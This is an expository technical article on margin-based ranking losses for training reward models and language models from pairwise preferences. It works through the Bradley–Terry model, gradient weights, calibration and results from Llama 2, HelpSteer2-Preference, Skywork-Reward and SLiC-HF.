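# Margin-based ranking losses for training models from pairwise preferences

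## Preference pairs, score gaps and target margins

Margin-based ranking losses train models from comparisons. Each training example contains two items, one better than the other, and the loss pushes the model to score the better item higher by a set amount, whereas an ordinary ranking loss specifies no amount. Search engines were the first to use these losses, for ranking web pages. Developers of large language models now apply very similar formulas to model responses, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to define what makes an answer good. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives such hard-to-specify goals as the main reason the field arose.

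Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A person or another model may do the marking. A scoring model then gives each response a number. This is usually a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. Developers use the score to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward in further training. The language model being trained, called the policy, can also supply the score. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the score in direct preference optimization (DPO) as an "implicit reward", computed from how much more probable the policy makes a response than a frozen reference copy does.

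Whatever produces the scores, the losses below depend on one quantity, the score gap:

u = score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response

If the chosen response scores 2.3 and the rejected one 1.1, the gap is 1.2. A positive gap means the model ranks the pair correctly.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its logistic loss

To turn a gap into a probability, most work on preferences uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of i, leaves a function of the gap alone:

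P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) = σ(u)

Here σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75% and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) fitted Elo ratings to about 6,000 comparisons between language models, using the same loss they used for preference pairs. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, or a score gap of about 0.58.

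The model assumes that score gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If 75% of judges prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then A must lead C by 2.20 and 90% must prefer A to C. Judges need not behave like that. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no assignment of single scores can reproduce.

Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood means minimising the negative log of the probability the model gives to the observed choice. This is the logistic loss, −log σ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)). It is 2.13 when the gap u is −2, 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the gap is 2, and it never reaches zero.

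### From ranking machines to language models

Ranking methods that require a margin as well as the right order predate language models. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999) recast learning ordered labels, such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant", as classification on pairs. A linear function w·x scores each object, and in every pair with different labels the better object should lead by at least 1 − ξ, where the slack ξ ≥ 0 allows violations. Training minimises ‖w‖² plus a constant times the sum of the slacks. If u is the score gap, the smallest slack a pair needs is max(0, 1 − u). This is the hinge loss, which falls linearly as the gap grows and is zero once the gap reaches 1.

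For a linear scorer, the target margin of 1 is arbitrary. Doubling w doubles every score gap, so without the penalty on ‖w‖², any w that orders the pairs correctly could be scaled up to meet a target of 1, or of 100. A target margin therefore has meaning only relative to a scale set elsewhere in the method, for instance by a norm penalty or a coefficient in front of the score.

Herbrich and colleagues bounded the probability that a function that orders all its training pairs correctly will misorder a new pair. The bound tightens as the smallest score gap in the training data grows, which is a theoretical reason to want wide gaps. Their simulation supports the margin less directly. With five ranks and between 5 and 45 training points, their method learned much faster than a support vector classifier that treated the ranks as unrelated classes, but its results were very close to those of support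 vector regression. The gain seems to come from using the order of the labels, which both their method and support vector regression do.

Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) applied the same constraint to clicks. A user who reads down a results page and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 has passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, and links 2, 4, 5 and 6 before choosing link 7. Each skip yields a pair in which the clicked link is preferred to the skipped one. Joachims wanted as few misordered pairs as possible, but minimising that count is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. His ranking support vector machine instead minimises a surrogate loss, the hinge, which is an upper bound on the count. After training on a couple of hundred examples, his search function gave its group of users better results than Google did.

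RankNet, a neural network for web search built at Microsoft, had no target margin. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) trained it to minimize the cross-entropy between σ(u) and a target probability P for each pair. When P is 1, this is the logistic loss. P could also lie between 0 and 1, and they suggested measuring it by asking several people about the same pair. The ideal gap is then the log odds of the target, log(P / (1 − P)). In nearly all of their experiments, though, they set P to 0 or 1.

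Both approaches are also used in language-model training. Liu and colleagues proved that DPO on single pairs is RankNet's logistic loss applied to implicit rewards, and that a normalised version of another method, SLiC, is Joachims's hinge loss with a target margin of 1.

### One word for several quantities

The literature uses "margin" for several things. Joachims uses it for the geometric distance between the closest two items once the scorer has projected them onto a line. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, uses it for the score gap itself. Lambert writes "margin" for the gap that the designer requires and "reward margin" for the gap that the model has reached. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes RankNet's loss as incorporating a margin because two documents with equal scores still incur a loss of log 2 and so still move apart.

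The score gap, u, is the gap the model has reached, and the target margin, m, is the gap the loss trains it to reach. The designer chooses m directly or derives it from the data or a teacher model. Both quantities can be called the "margin". A "margin" that rises steadily in a training log is u, while an experiment that compares margins of 0.5 and 1 varies m.

One reason to use a target margin is that a preference label doesn't record how much better one response is. Annotators often grade this difference, but according to Lambert the usual practice is to keep only the winner. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses of quality 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, which have the same ordering as three of quality 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Most methods train on the two lists identically. A target margin that varies from pair to pair can restore some of the lost information. A constant margin treats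 all pairs alike, so it can't restore any, but it does change how strongly training pushes on each pair, as can be seen from the gradient.

### Four losses and their gradients

Take the derivative of the loss with respect to u and reverse its sign. The result is the gradient weight, the strength with which a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. For the logistic loss:

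d/du log(1 + e^(−u)) = −e^(−u) / (1 + e^(−u)) = −1 / (1 + e^u)

The weight is thus 1 / (1 + e^u), or 1 − σ(u), which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. Putting a target margin m inside the logistic loss replaces u with u − m, so the weight becomes 1 / (1 + e^(u − m)) and its curve shifts right by m. The two right-hand columns use m = 1.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight | Weight at u = 0 | Weight at u = 2 |
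|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 1 / (1 + e^u) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Shifted logistic | log(1 + e^(−(u − m))) | 1 / (1 + e^(u − m)) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − u) | 1 below m, 0 above | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | (u − m)² | 2(m − u) | 2 | −2 |

The shift raises the weight by about half for a pair with equal scores and more than doubles it for a pair that already has a gap of 2. For pairs far beyond the target, the ratio of the two weights approaches e^m, about 2.7. For a pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −2, the weight only rises from 0.88 to 0.95. So a target margin in a logistic loss mostly affects pairs that the model has already ordered correctly.

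Adjusting the scores cannot absorb a constant margin m, so the margin changes the objective itself. Adding m to the score of every chosen response does not work, because each response has only one score and may win one comparison but lose another. Gaikwad gives a test for such cases. The score gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A always sum to zero, so any term that adjusting the scores could absorb must also sum to zero around this cycle. A constant margin sums to 3m, which is not zero for a positive margin.

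Only the squared loss has a weight that turns negative beyond the target. With m = 1 and a gap of 2, for example, training pulls the two scores back together. Gaikwad writes that a squared loss encourages the gap to exceed a fixed target, which leaves out this penalty for overshooting. The squared loss is also very sensitive to bad labels. If the model puts a mislabelled pair at a gap of −10, the logistic weight is close to 1 and the squared weight is 22. Burges and colleagues favoured their own loss for the same reason, since it grows only linearly for badly misordered pairs and so should cope better with noise than a quadratic.

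### Where each loss settles when annotators disagree

Suppose that many annotators compare responses A and B, and 75% prefer A. Let u now be the score of A minus the score of B. Each annotator who chose A contributes loss(u), and each who chose B contributes loss(−u), with the target margin applied in favor of B. The expected loss is 0.75 × loss(u) + 0.25 × loss(−u). Assume that m = 1 and that u can take any value for this pair. The results that follow are derived from the formulas, not measured. A real model differs because many pairs share the same parameters and training stops before reaching a minimum.

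The derivative of the plain logistic loss is zero when 0.75 × (1 − σ(u)) = 0.25 × σ(u), which gives σ(u) = 0.75 and u = log 3, or about 1.10. At that point the model's probability equals the share of annotators who prefer A, which agrees with the log-odds formula for RankNet.

The shifted logistic loss balances at a different point:

0.75 / (1 + e^(u − 1)) = 0.25 / (1 + e^(−u − 1))

With z = e^u and c = e^(−1), this becomes c·z² − 2z − 3c = 0. The positive root is z = 5.94, so u = 1.78. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to 86%, although 75% of people agree on the pair. The estimate is too high because the loss treats σ(u − 1) as the probability that A wins and σ(−u − 1) as the probability that B wins. At u = 0 both are 0.27, which leaves 0.46 for a third outcome, such as a tie, that the annotators could not choose. Larger margins increase the error because the gap grows almost one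 for one with m. At m = 3 the gap is about 3.7, which converts to 98%.

When the margin m is 1 and 75% of the labels for a pair agree, the expected hinge loss for a score gap u between −1 and 1 is 0.75(1 − u) + 0.25(1 + u) = 1 − 0.5u, which falls as u rises. Above 1, the first term is zero and the second, 0.25(1 + u), keeps rising, so the minimum is at exactly 1. This holds for any majority short of unanimity. The expected squared loss is lowest when u equals m times the difference between the majority and minority shares, which here is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

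| Share preferring A | Logistic | Shifted logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | no finite minimum | no finite minimum | any gap of at least 1 | 1 |

### Calibration

The difference between 75% and 86% is one of calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Askell and colleagues explain that a calibrated model is correct 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. For preference pairs, a model is right when an annotator picks the response with the higher score.

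The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by predicted probability, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. The error in each bin is the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the share of predictions that were right. The ECE is the average of these errors, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair in a test set, a model at the minimum of the shifted logistic loss would predict a probability of 86%, be right 75% of the time and have an ECE of 0.11. At the minimum of the plain logistic loss, its ECE would be zero.

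A model can have a low ECE without having learned anything. If it gives every response the same score, its scores imply a probability of 50% for every pair. When the pairs come in random order and ties go to the first response, it is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. A model with a high ECE may still retain information about how many annotators agree. Under the shifted logistic loss, a larger majority still produces a larger gap, so someone who knows m can convert the gap of 1.78 back to 75%. The squared loss also allows this, with a majority share of (1 + u/m) / 2. The hinge loss does not, because its gap is 1 whether 55%, 75% or 95% of annotators agree. That gap always converts to 73%, which is close to the true share only in the 75% case.

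### Unanimous labels

When every annotator prefers A, both logistic losses keep falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises either. The hinge loss is zero at any gap of 1 or more, while the squared loss is zero only at a gap of exactly 1.

The loss also treats a pair as unanimous if it has a single label or if the dataset keeps only the majority verdict. The 75% in the earlier calculation can then arise only across pairs that the model cannot tell apart, some labelled one way and some the other. A model large enough to tell the pairs apart can fit each label separately and widen every gap without limit. The push to widen a gap fades as the gap grows, with the logistic weight falling to 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. With a target margin m, the weight reaches the same values at gaps larger by m. In practice, the length of training largely determines how wide the gaps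 become. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train a reward model for one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

The squared loss cannot always meet its target margins when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose all annotators rank A above B and B above C, and m = 1 for all three pairs. If the gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1, the gap from A to C must be 2, but its target is 1. The total squared loss is smallest at gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, which miss the target on every pair. The hinge loss is zero at gaps of 1, 1 and 2.

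## Llama 2: margins set by annotators' ratings

In 2023 Meta trained reward models for the chat version of Llama 2, its openly released family of language models, on comparisons that recorded how much better the chosen response was. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and had to pick one, then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, some about helpfulness and some about safety, and trained a separate reward model for each.

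The ratings set the target margin in a shifted logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(u − m(rating))

Touvron and colleagues tried two margin schedules on the helpfulness model and compared both with the plain logistic loss. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
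|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy improves most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 percentage points with the large margin. The overall average rises by only half a point, partly because near-ties were common. (Consistent with this, the average without a margin is 62.5%, well below the simple mean of the four categories, 65.1%.) Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

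The large margin did slightly worse than no margin on near-ties. Both schedules give these pairs a margin of 0, so their loss is unchanged. But when the model scores both responses equally, a margin of 3 raises the gradient weight of a clear pair from 0.50 to 0.95, which leaves near-ties with a smaller share of each update. That may explain the drop, but 0.2 points could also be noise. Meta held out 1,000 pairs per batch, so the test set has at most 14,000 pairs, and each average has a sampling error of at least 0.4 points. The three models scored the same pairs, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than that error suggests.

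### Two clusters of scores

Training with a margin also split the reward model's scores into a high cluster and a low one, as seen in histograms of the test set. The larger margin made the split more pronounced.

The formula for the shifted loss suggests why. Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer the same response in a pair that they rate "significantly better". The plain logistic loss is minimized at a score gap of 2.2. The small margin raises that gap to 3.1, and the large margin raises it to 5.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the three gaps correspond to probabilities of 90%, 96% and 99%. The margin doesn't widen the gap this way for near-ties, so it further separates clearly good responses from clearly bad ones but does little to separate responses of similar quality.

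Touvron and colleagues worried about the effect on reinforcement learning, particularly on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples responses from a model and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They noted that PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and suggested future work on calibrating the scores. They did not explain the mechanism, but PPO uses the size of each reward. If scores form two clusters, two good responses may earn almost the same reward, so training has little information about which is better. A small edit that moves a response from one cluster to the other could also change its reward sharply.

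For its first four rounds of training from human feedback, Meta used only rejection sampling. It generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on it. This choice depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the gaps between them does no harm. Meta then added PPO. The margin experiment did not compare chat models trained with and without the margin, so the concern about stretched gaps remained a conjecture.

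Meta checked its reward models against absolute grades from three annotators, who rated each response on a seven-point scale. The average reward rose with the grade. Touvron and colleagues therefore call the models well calibrated, but this is a weaker property than having predicted probabilities that match observed choices. The average would also rise if the scores formed two clusters and a larger share of the higher-graded responses fell in the upper one.

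### Llama 3 drops the margin

A year later, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 but otherwise kept the reward model's objective the same as for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures.

One possible explanation is that the ratings had become less informative. As Llama 2 improved, annotators found its responses harder to tell apart, and the share of near-ties, which have no margin, rose sharply from batch to batch. This can be only part of the explanation, because the Llama 3 team filtered out pairs with similar responses before training. A larger dataset may also convey the strength of preferences without ratings. Annotators choose more consistently when one response is much better, and the plain logistic loss turns that consistency into a wider gap between their scores. With enough comparisons,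 the rating may add little. For some prompts, Llama 3's annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses and a new source of information about quality.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the subtracted margin as a common extension, though its formula has a single m for all pairs. Ratings can also be used in training without a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, replaces the single score with a probability distribution over quality grades and uses labels such as "good" and "bad" to shape it.

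The effect of the margin depends on how the ratings are collected. In an example from Lambert, annotators grade each response separately from 1 to 5, and the margin is the difference between the two grades, so a pair graded 5 and 2 gets a margin of 3. These margins sum to zero around any cycle of comparisons, so by Gaikwad's test the scores can absorb them. If each response has a fixed grade, the loss is at its minimum when every score equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry score plus the grade. Meta's margins can't generally be written as differences between grades. If A is "better" than B, B is "better" than C and A is "significantly better" than C, the large schedule gives margins of 2, 2 and 3, and no set of individual grades has those differences.

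### Subtracting the margin or multiplying the loss

A rating can also enter the loss as a multiplier:

scaled loss = −m × log σ(u)

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two forms on the same data. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale with no tie option. The team averaged the three most similar judgments and discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. That left about 6,800 training pairs with strengths of 1, 2 or 3. The team trained models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

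| Starting point | Plain logistic | Margin subtracted | Loss multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained to predict helpfulness grades | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any training on pairs, and only the multiplied loss improved on that score. In the runs that started from the language model, the plain and subtracted losses had equal averages but large differences in individual categories. Subtracting the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8.

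To explain the result, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compare loss values. For a pair of strength 3 that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 1, the subtracted form gives a loss of 2.13 and the multiplied form 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. That part of the explanation is doubtful, because the gradient of the subtracted loss always widens the gap and never reverses it. The gradient weights for a pair of strength 3 point to a different explanation:

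| Score gap u | Plain logistic | Margin subtracted | Loss multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

At a gap of 1, subtracting the margin and multiplying by it give gradients of about the same size. They differ most on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, where multiplying triples the gradient and subtracting hardly changes it. They also differ on pairs that already have a wide gap, where the gradient almost disappears with multiplying but not with subtracting. RewardBench measures only whether the order is right, so a loss that concentrates on misordered pairs has an advantage there.

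Multiplying the loss by m also distorts calibration less than subtracting a margin. It is equivalent to showing the model the same pair m times. If 75% of annotators prefer A and everyone rates the preference at 3, the factor cancels, and the score gap that minimizes the loss still corresponds to a 75% probability. Subtracting a margin of 3 raises that probability to 98%. The multiplied loss does become overconfident if the majority feels more strongly than the minority. If the majority's rating is 3 and the minority's is 1, the same split gives weights of 9 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 90%.

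The benchmark differences are small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model partly by their RewardBench scores, which inflates the results somewhat. The multiplied loss also depends on clean ratings. When the team kept the pairs with wide disagreement, the multiplied loss's best score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, a drop larger than its 0.7-point lead over the subtracted loss.

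*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) calls the multiplied form a "margin based" objective, although that form sets no target for the gap. A reported gain from a "margin loss" may therefore come from reweighting the pairs.

### Constant margins in Skywork-Reward

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested eight losses on a 27-billion-parameter model and about 80,000 preference pairs. The plain logistic loss had the best RewardBench average, 93.8. A hinge loss with a constant margin scored 93.3 and a squared loss 92.3. Most of the squared loss's deficit came from ordinary chat, where it scored 90.2 against the logistic loss's 95.8, though it did slightly better on safety and reasoning. Its penalty for overshooting could explain the chat result, since many chat pairs are easy and would otherwise reach wide gaps, but the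 experiment did not test this.

The comparison did not include Llama 2's loss or any other margin based on ratings, so it is evidence only against constant margins. Even that evidence is limited, because the half-point lead over the hinge loss is no larger than the effect of a modest change in the data. Removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts might overlap with RewardBench raised the plain model's score from 93.8 to 94.3.

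### Margins without human ratings

Many preference datasets contain no ratings. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to rate pairs in four categories much like Meta's. Subtracting the resulting margins raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had rated and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the full test set, gains slightly larger than Meta's average. They also proposed a margin that needs no ratings. It equals the average score gap in the current training batch and applies only to pairs whose gap is below that average. This margin rises as the model's gaps widen.

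Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same data in different orders and used their average reward gap on each pair as its margin. GPT-4's agreement with the original labels rose with the average gap. It agreed on 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the most negative gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps.

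The formula in the paper places the margin outside the logarithm, where a fixed number has no effect on the gradient. The team presumably meant to subtract the margin inside the logarithm, as in Llama 2, because the text describes the same purpose. The paper reports that adding the margin to all pairs improved the reward model. The improvement was minor on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, because their gaps were already wide.

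The margin did not solve the problem of wrong labels. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, which suggests that many of their labels were wrong. If the margin is subtracted as defined, it only halves the gradient on such a pair. For one example in the paper, with an average gap of −5.86, the gradient weight at that gap is almost 1 under the plain logistic loss and 0.5 with the margin, still in the direction of the suspect label. The margin-only model therefore overfitted the noise much as the plain one did. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PPO without the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, policies trained on either reward model drifted quickly and erratically in the later stages. Reward models trained with flipped or softened labels for suspect pairs gave steadier runs. This is some evidence on Meta's worry about PPO, since training was unstable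 with the margin but also with the plain loss.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues replace ratings with a second comparison. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which shows the stronger preference. The current score gap of the weaker pair then becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(u_strong − u_weak)

Training treats u_weak as a constant because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker pair. To keep training stable, the method also limits the margin to a fixed range and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The margin can take any value within that range, and annotators don't have to agree on what "significantly better" means.

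The experiments applied the idea to policies trained with DPO, where the implicit reward supplies the scores. (Other per-pair margins for policies are covered later.) The data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses scored by language models. A larger difference between two responses' scores meant a stronger preference. The team built comparisons by "balanced" sampling, which compares every pair with two weaker ones, and by random sampling, which makes strong pairs appear more often. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The win rates against plain DPO are based on a separate reward model's judgments, and the last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

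| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference, subtracted | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference, multiplied | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference comparisons, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

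The margins may not be responsible for the 80% accuracy. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, accuracy under balanced sampling rose slightly. They conclude that the gain may come mainly from showing the model more weak pairs. However, the win rates of both versions fell with uninformative labels, so the strength labels seem to improve response quality.

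A more realistic test used 5,000 pairs and had GPT-4.1 compare the preferences. Random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the subtracted score difference won 56.9%. Its lead on AlpacaEval, 11.1% to 10.4%, was within the margin of error. Neither experiment used human annotators, so it is still unclear whether people find comparing preferences easier than giving ratings, or do it more consistently.

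It is still unclear whether the multiplied or the subtracted loss leads to better responses. In both experiments the multiplied loss ordered test pairs slightly better, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but the subtracted loss produced better responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, had found the multiplied loss best when they trained policies with DPO. Its lead was small, though. It scored 8.74 on MT Bench, where a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the subtracted loss scored 8.58. On two other benchmarks the two losses were within 0.3 points of each other.

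### Computing the margin during training

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes the margin from the reward model's own probabilities, so it needs neither ratings nor extra comparisons. The paper trains reward models for role-playing chatbots, where annotation requires expert knowledge of the characters. The reward model can still generate text, and the "act-adaptive margin" is the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The margin is large when the model's predictions agree with the label and small or negative when they don't. A second loss term maintains the model's ability to predict text, so that these probabilities remain useful.

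One reward model scored responses for consistency with the character's background, and the other scored how engaging they were. The tests measured the models' agreement with human preferences on 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 with new characters.

| Training method | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
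| Margin and text-prediction term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus automatically selected extra data | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The margin gives the largest single gain in both columns, and its 8.5 and 6.4 points are far more than ratings added in Llama 2. But the baseline, trained on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each model, scored 50.8% and 52.0% on new characters, barely above chance, so it had much more room for improvement than Meta's did with over a million comparisons. A possible flaw in the formula is that it sums log-probabilities over all the words in a response, so a long rejected response tends to get a large margin even if it is only slightly worse.

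## SLiC-HF: a hinge loss on response likelihoods

ChARM uses a model's log-probabilities to set the target margin. Log-probabilities can also serve as the score itself, so that no separate reward model is needed to score the responses. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The log-likelihood of the whole response, log π(response), is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. With log-likelihoods as scores, the score gap is

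u = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

Widening this gap directly changes what the model is likely to write. Unlike the gap for the linear scorers in early ranking methods, it also has a fixed scale, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. A gap of 1 always means the model is e (about 2.7) times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one.

### BRIO: margins that grow with rank

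Ordinary training leaves log-likelihoods that rank outputs little better than chance, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *BRIO*. They compared pairs of news summaries written by BART, a summarisation model, using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference. BART gave the summary with the higher ROUGE score the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. It had been trained to raise the probability of the reference summary, but never to rank other summaries against each other.

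BRIO generates 16 candidate summaries per article, orders them by ROUGE and applies a hinge loss to every pair. The target margin between the candidates ranked i and j is λ(j − i), so the best candidate's score must exceed the second's by λ and the last's by 15λ. Scores that drop by λ at each rank satisfy all of these margins.

The score is the log-likelihood divided by the response's length raised to a power α, which makes λ hard to interpret on its own. On CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles, the best settings were λ = 0.001 and α = 2. On XSum, which has shorter summaries, they were λ = 0.1 and α = 0.6. For two 60-token summaries, the CNN/DailyMail settings require a log-likelihood gap of 0.001 × 60², or 3.6, per rank. For two 25-token summaries, the XSum settings require a gap of only 0.1 × 25^0.6, or about 0.7, per rank, even though λ is 100 times larger.

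On CNN/DailyMail, ranking accuracy rose to 79.6% and the ROUGE-1 score of the model's own summaries rose from 44.3 to 47.8. These gains required adding the usual cross-entropy loss on the reference summary. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could select the best of several summaries but could no longer generate summaries itself. The hinge constrains only a summary's total log-likelihood, while generation depends on the probability of each token.

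BRIO also reduced overconfidence about individual tokens. On CNN/DailyMail, average confidence fell from 74% to 67% while accuracy rose from 37% to 43%, and the ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.27. A token counts as correct here if it matches the reference summary, so the result does not show that the model's score gaps predict people's choices.

### SLiC: a constant margin

In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). "Calibration" here means only that better responses get higher likelihoods. They compared four losses on four summarisation datasets, using a model with about 500 million parameters. The figures are average improvements in ROUGE over the same model before calibration.

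| Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Hinge, constant margin | 4.3% |
| Hinge, margin proportional to the difference in quality | 3.6% |
| Hinge, BRIO's rank-based margin | 3.5% |
| Expected quality, no margin | 3.5% |

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact quality. The evidence is fairly weak, because less than one percentage point separates the four losses and quality was measured automatically by similarity to the reference.

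They also found that about 85% of the improvement remained without any term to keep the model close to its starting point. This is hard to reconcile with BRIO, where the ranking loss alone destroyed the model's ability to write. One possible reason is that BRIO's margins are up to 15 times λ, so its hinge loss may keep changing the model for longer.

### The SLiC-HF loss

SLiC-HF replaces similarity to a reference with human preferences. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, give the loss as

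loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(target)

Here δ is the target margin. The first term corrects the order of the pair and is flat once the gap reaches δ, so it stops pushing the two likelihoods further apart. The second is a supervised term with weight λ, which raises the probability of a target text, either the reference response or the best-ranked candidate. This keeps the model close to its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory.

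In this example, δ = 1 and the model initially assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response than to the chosen one. We assume that each training step raises the chosen log-likelihood by 0.3 and lowers the rejected one by 0.3, and we omit the supervised term. The last column gives the weight the logistic loss would have at the same gap.

| Step | log π(chosen) | log π(rejected) | Gap u | Hinge loss | Hinge weight | Logistic weight |
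|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −42.0 | −41.2 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −41.7 | −41.5 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −41.4 | −41.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −41.1 | −42.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

After step 3, the pair adds nothing to the hinge loss. Updates for other pairs still change the same parameters, so the gap may later fall below 1 and make the pair's loss positive again.

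The hinge loss would also be zero if the two log-likelihoods had fallen to −45 and −46. The gap would still be 1, but the model would have become less likely to write either response and more likely to write something else. The supervised term counteracts this. However, it never reaches zero, because the target's probability can always rise further. If the target is also the chosen response, the supervised term keeps widening the gap after the hinge loss reaches zero.

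### Response length

As *RainbowPO* (2024) notes, SLiC-HF does not normalise for length. A fixed δ therefore requires a much smaller difference in probability per token when the responses are long. With δ = 1, the tokens of a 10-token chosen response must be about 10% more probable, on average, than those of a rejected response of the same length. For two 200-token responses, 0.5% is enough.

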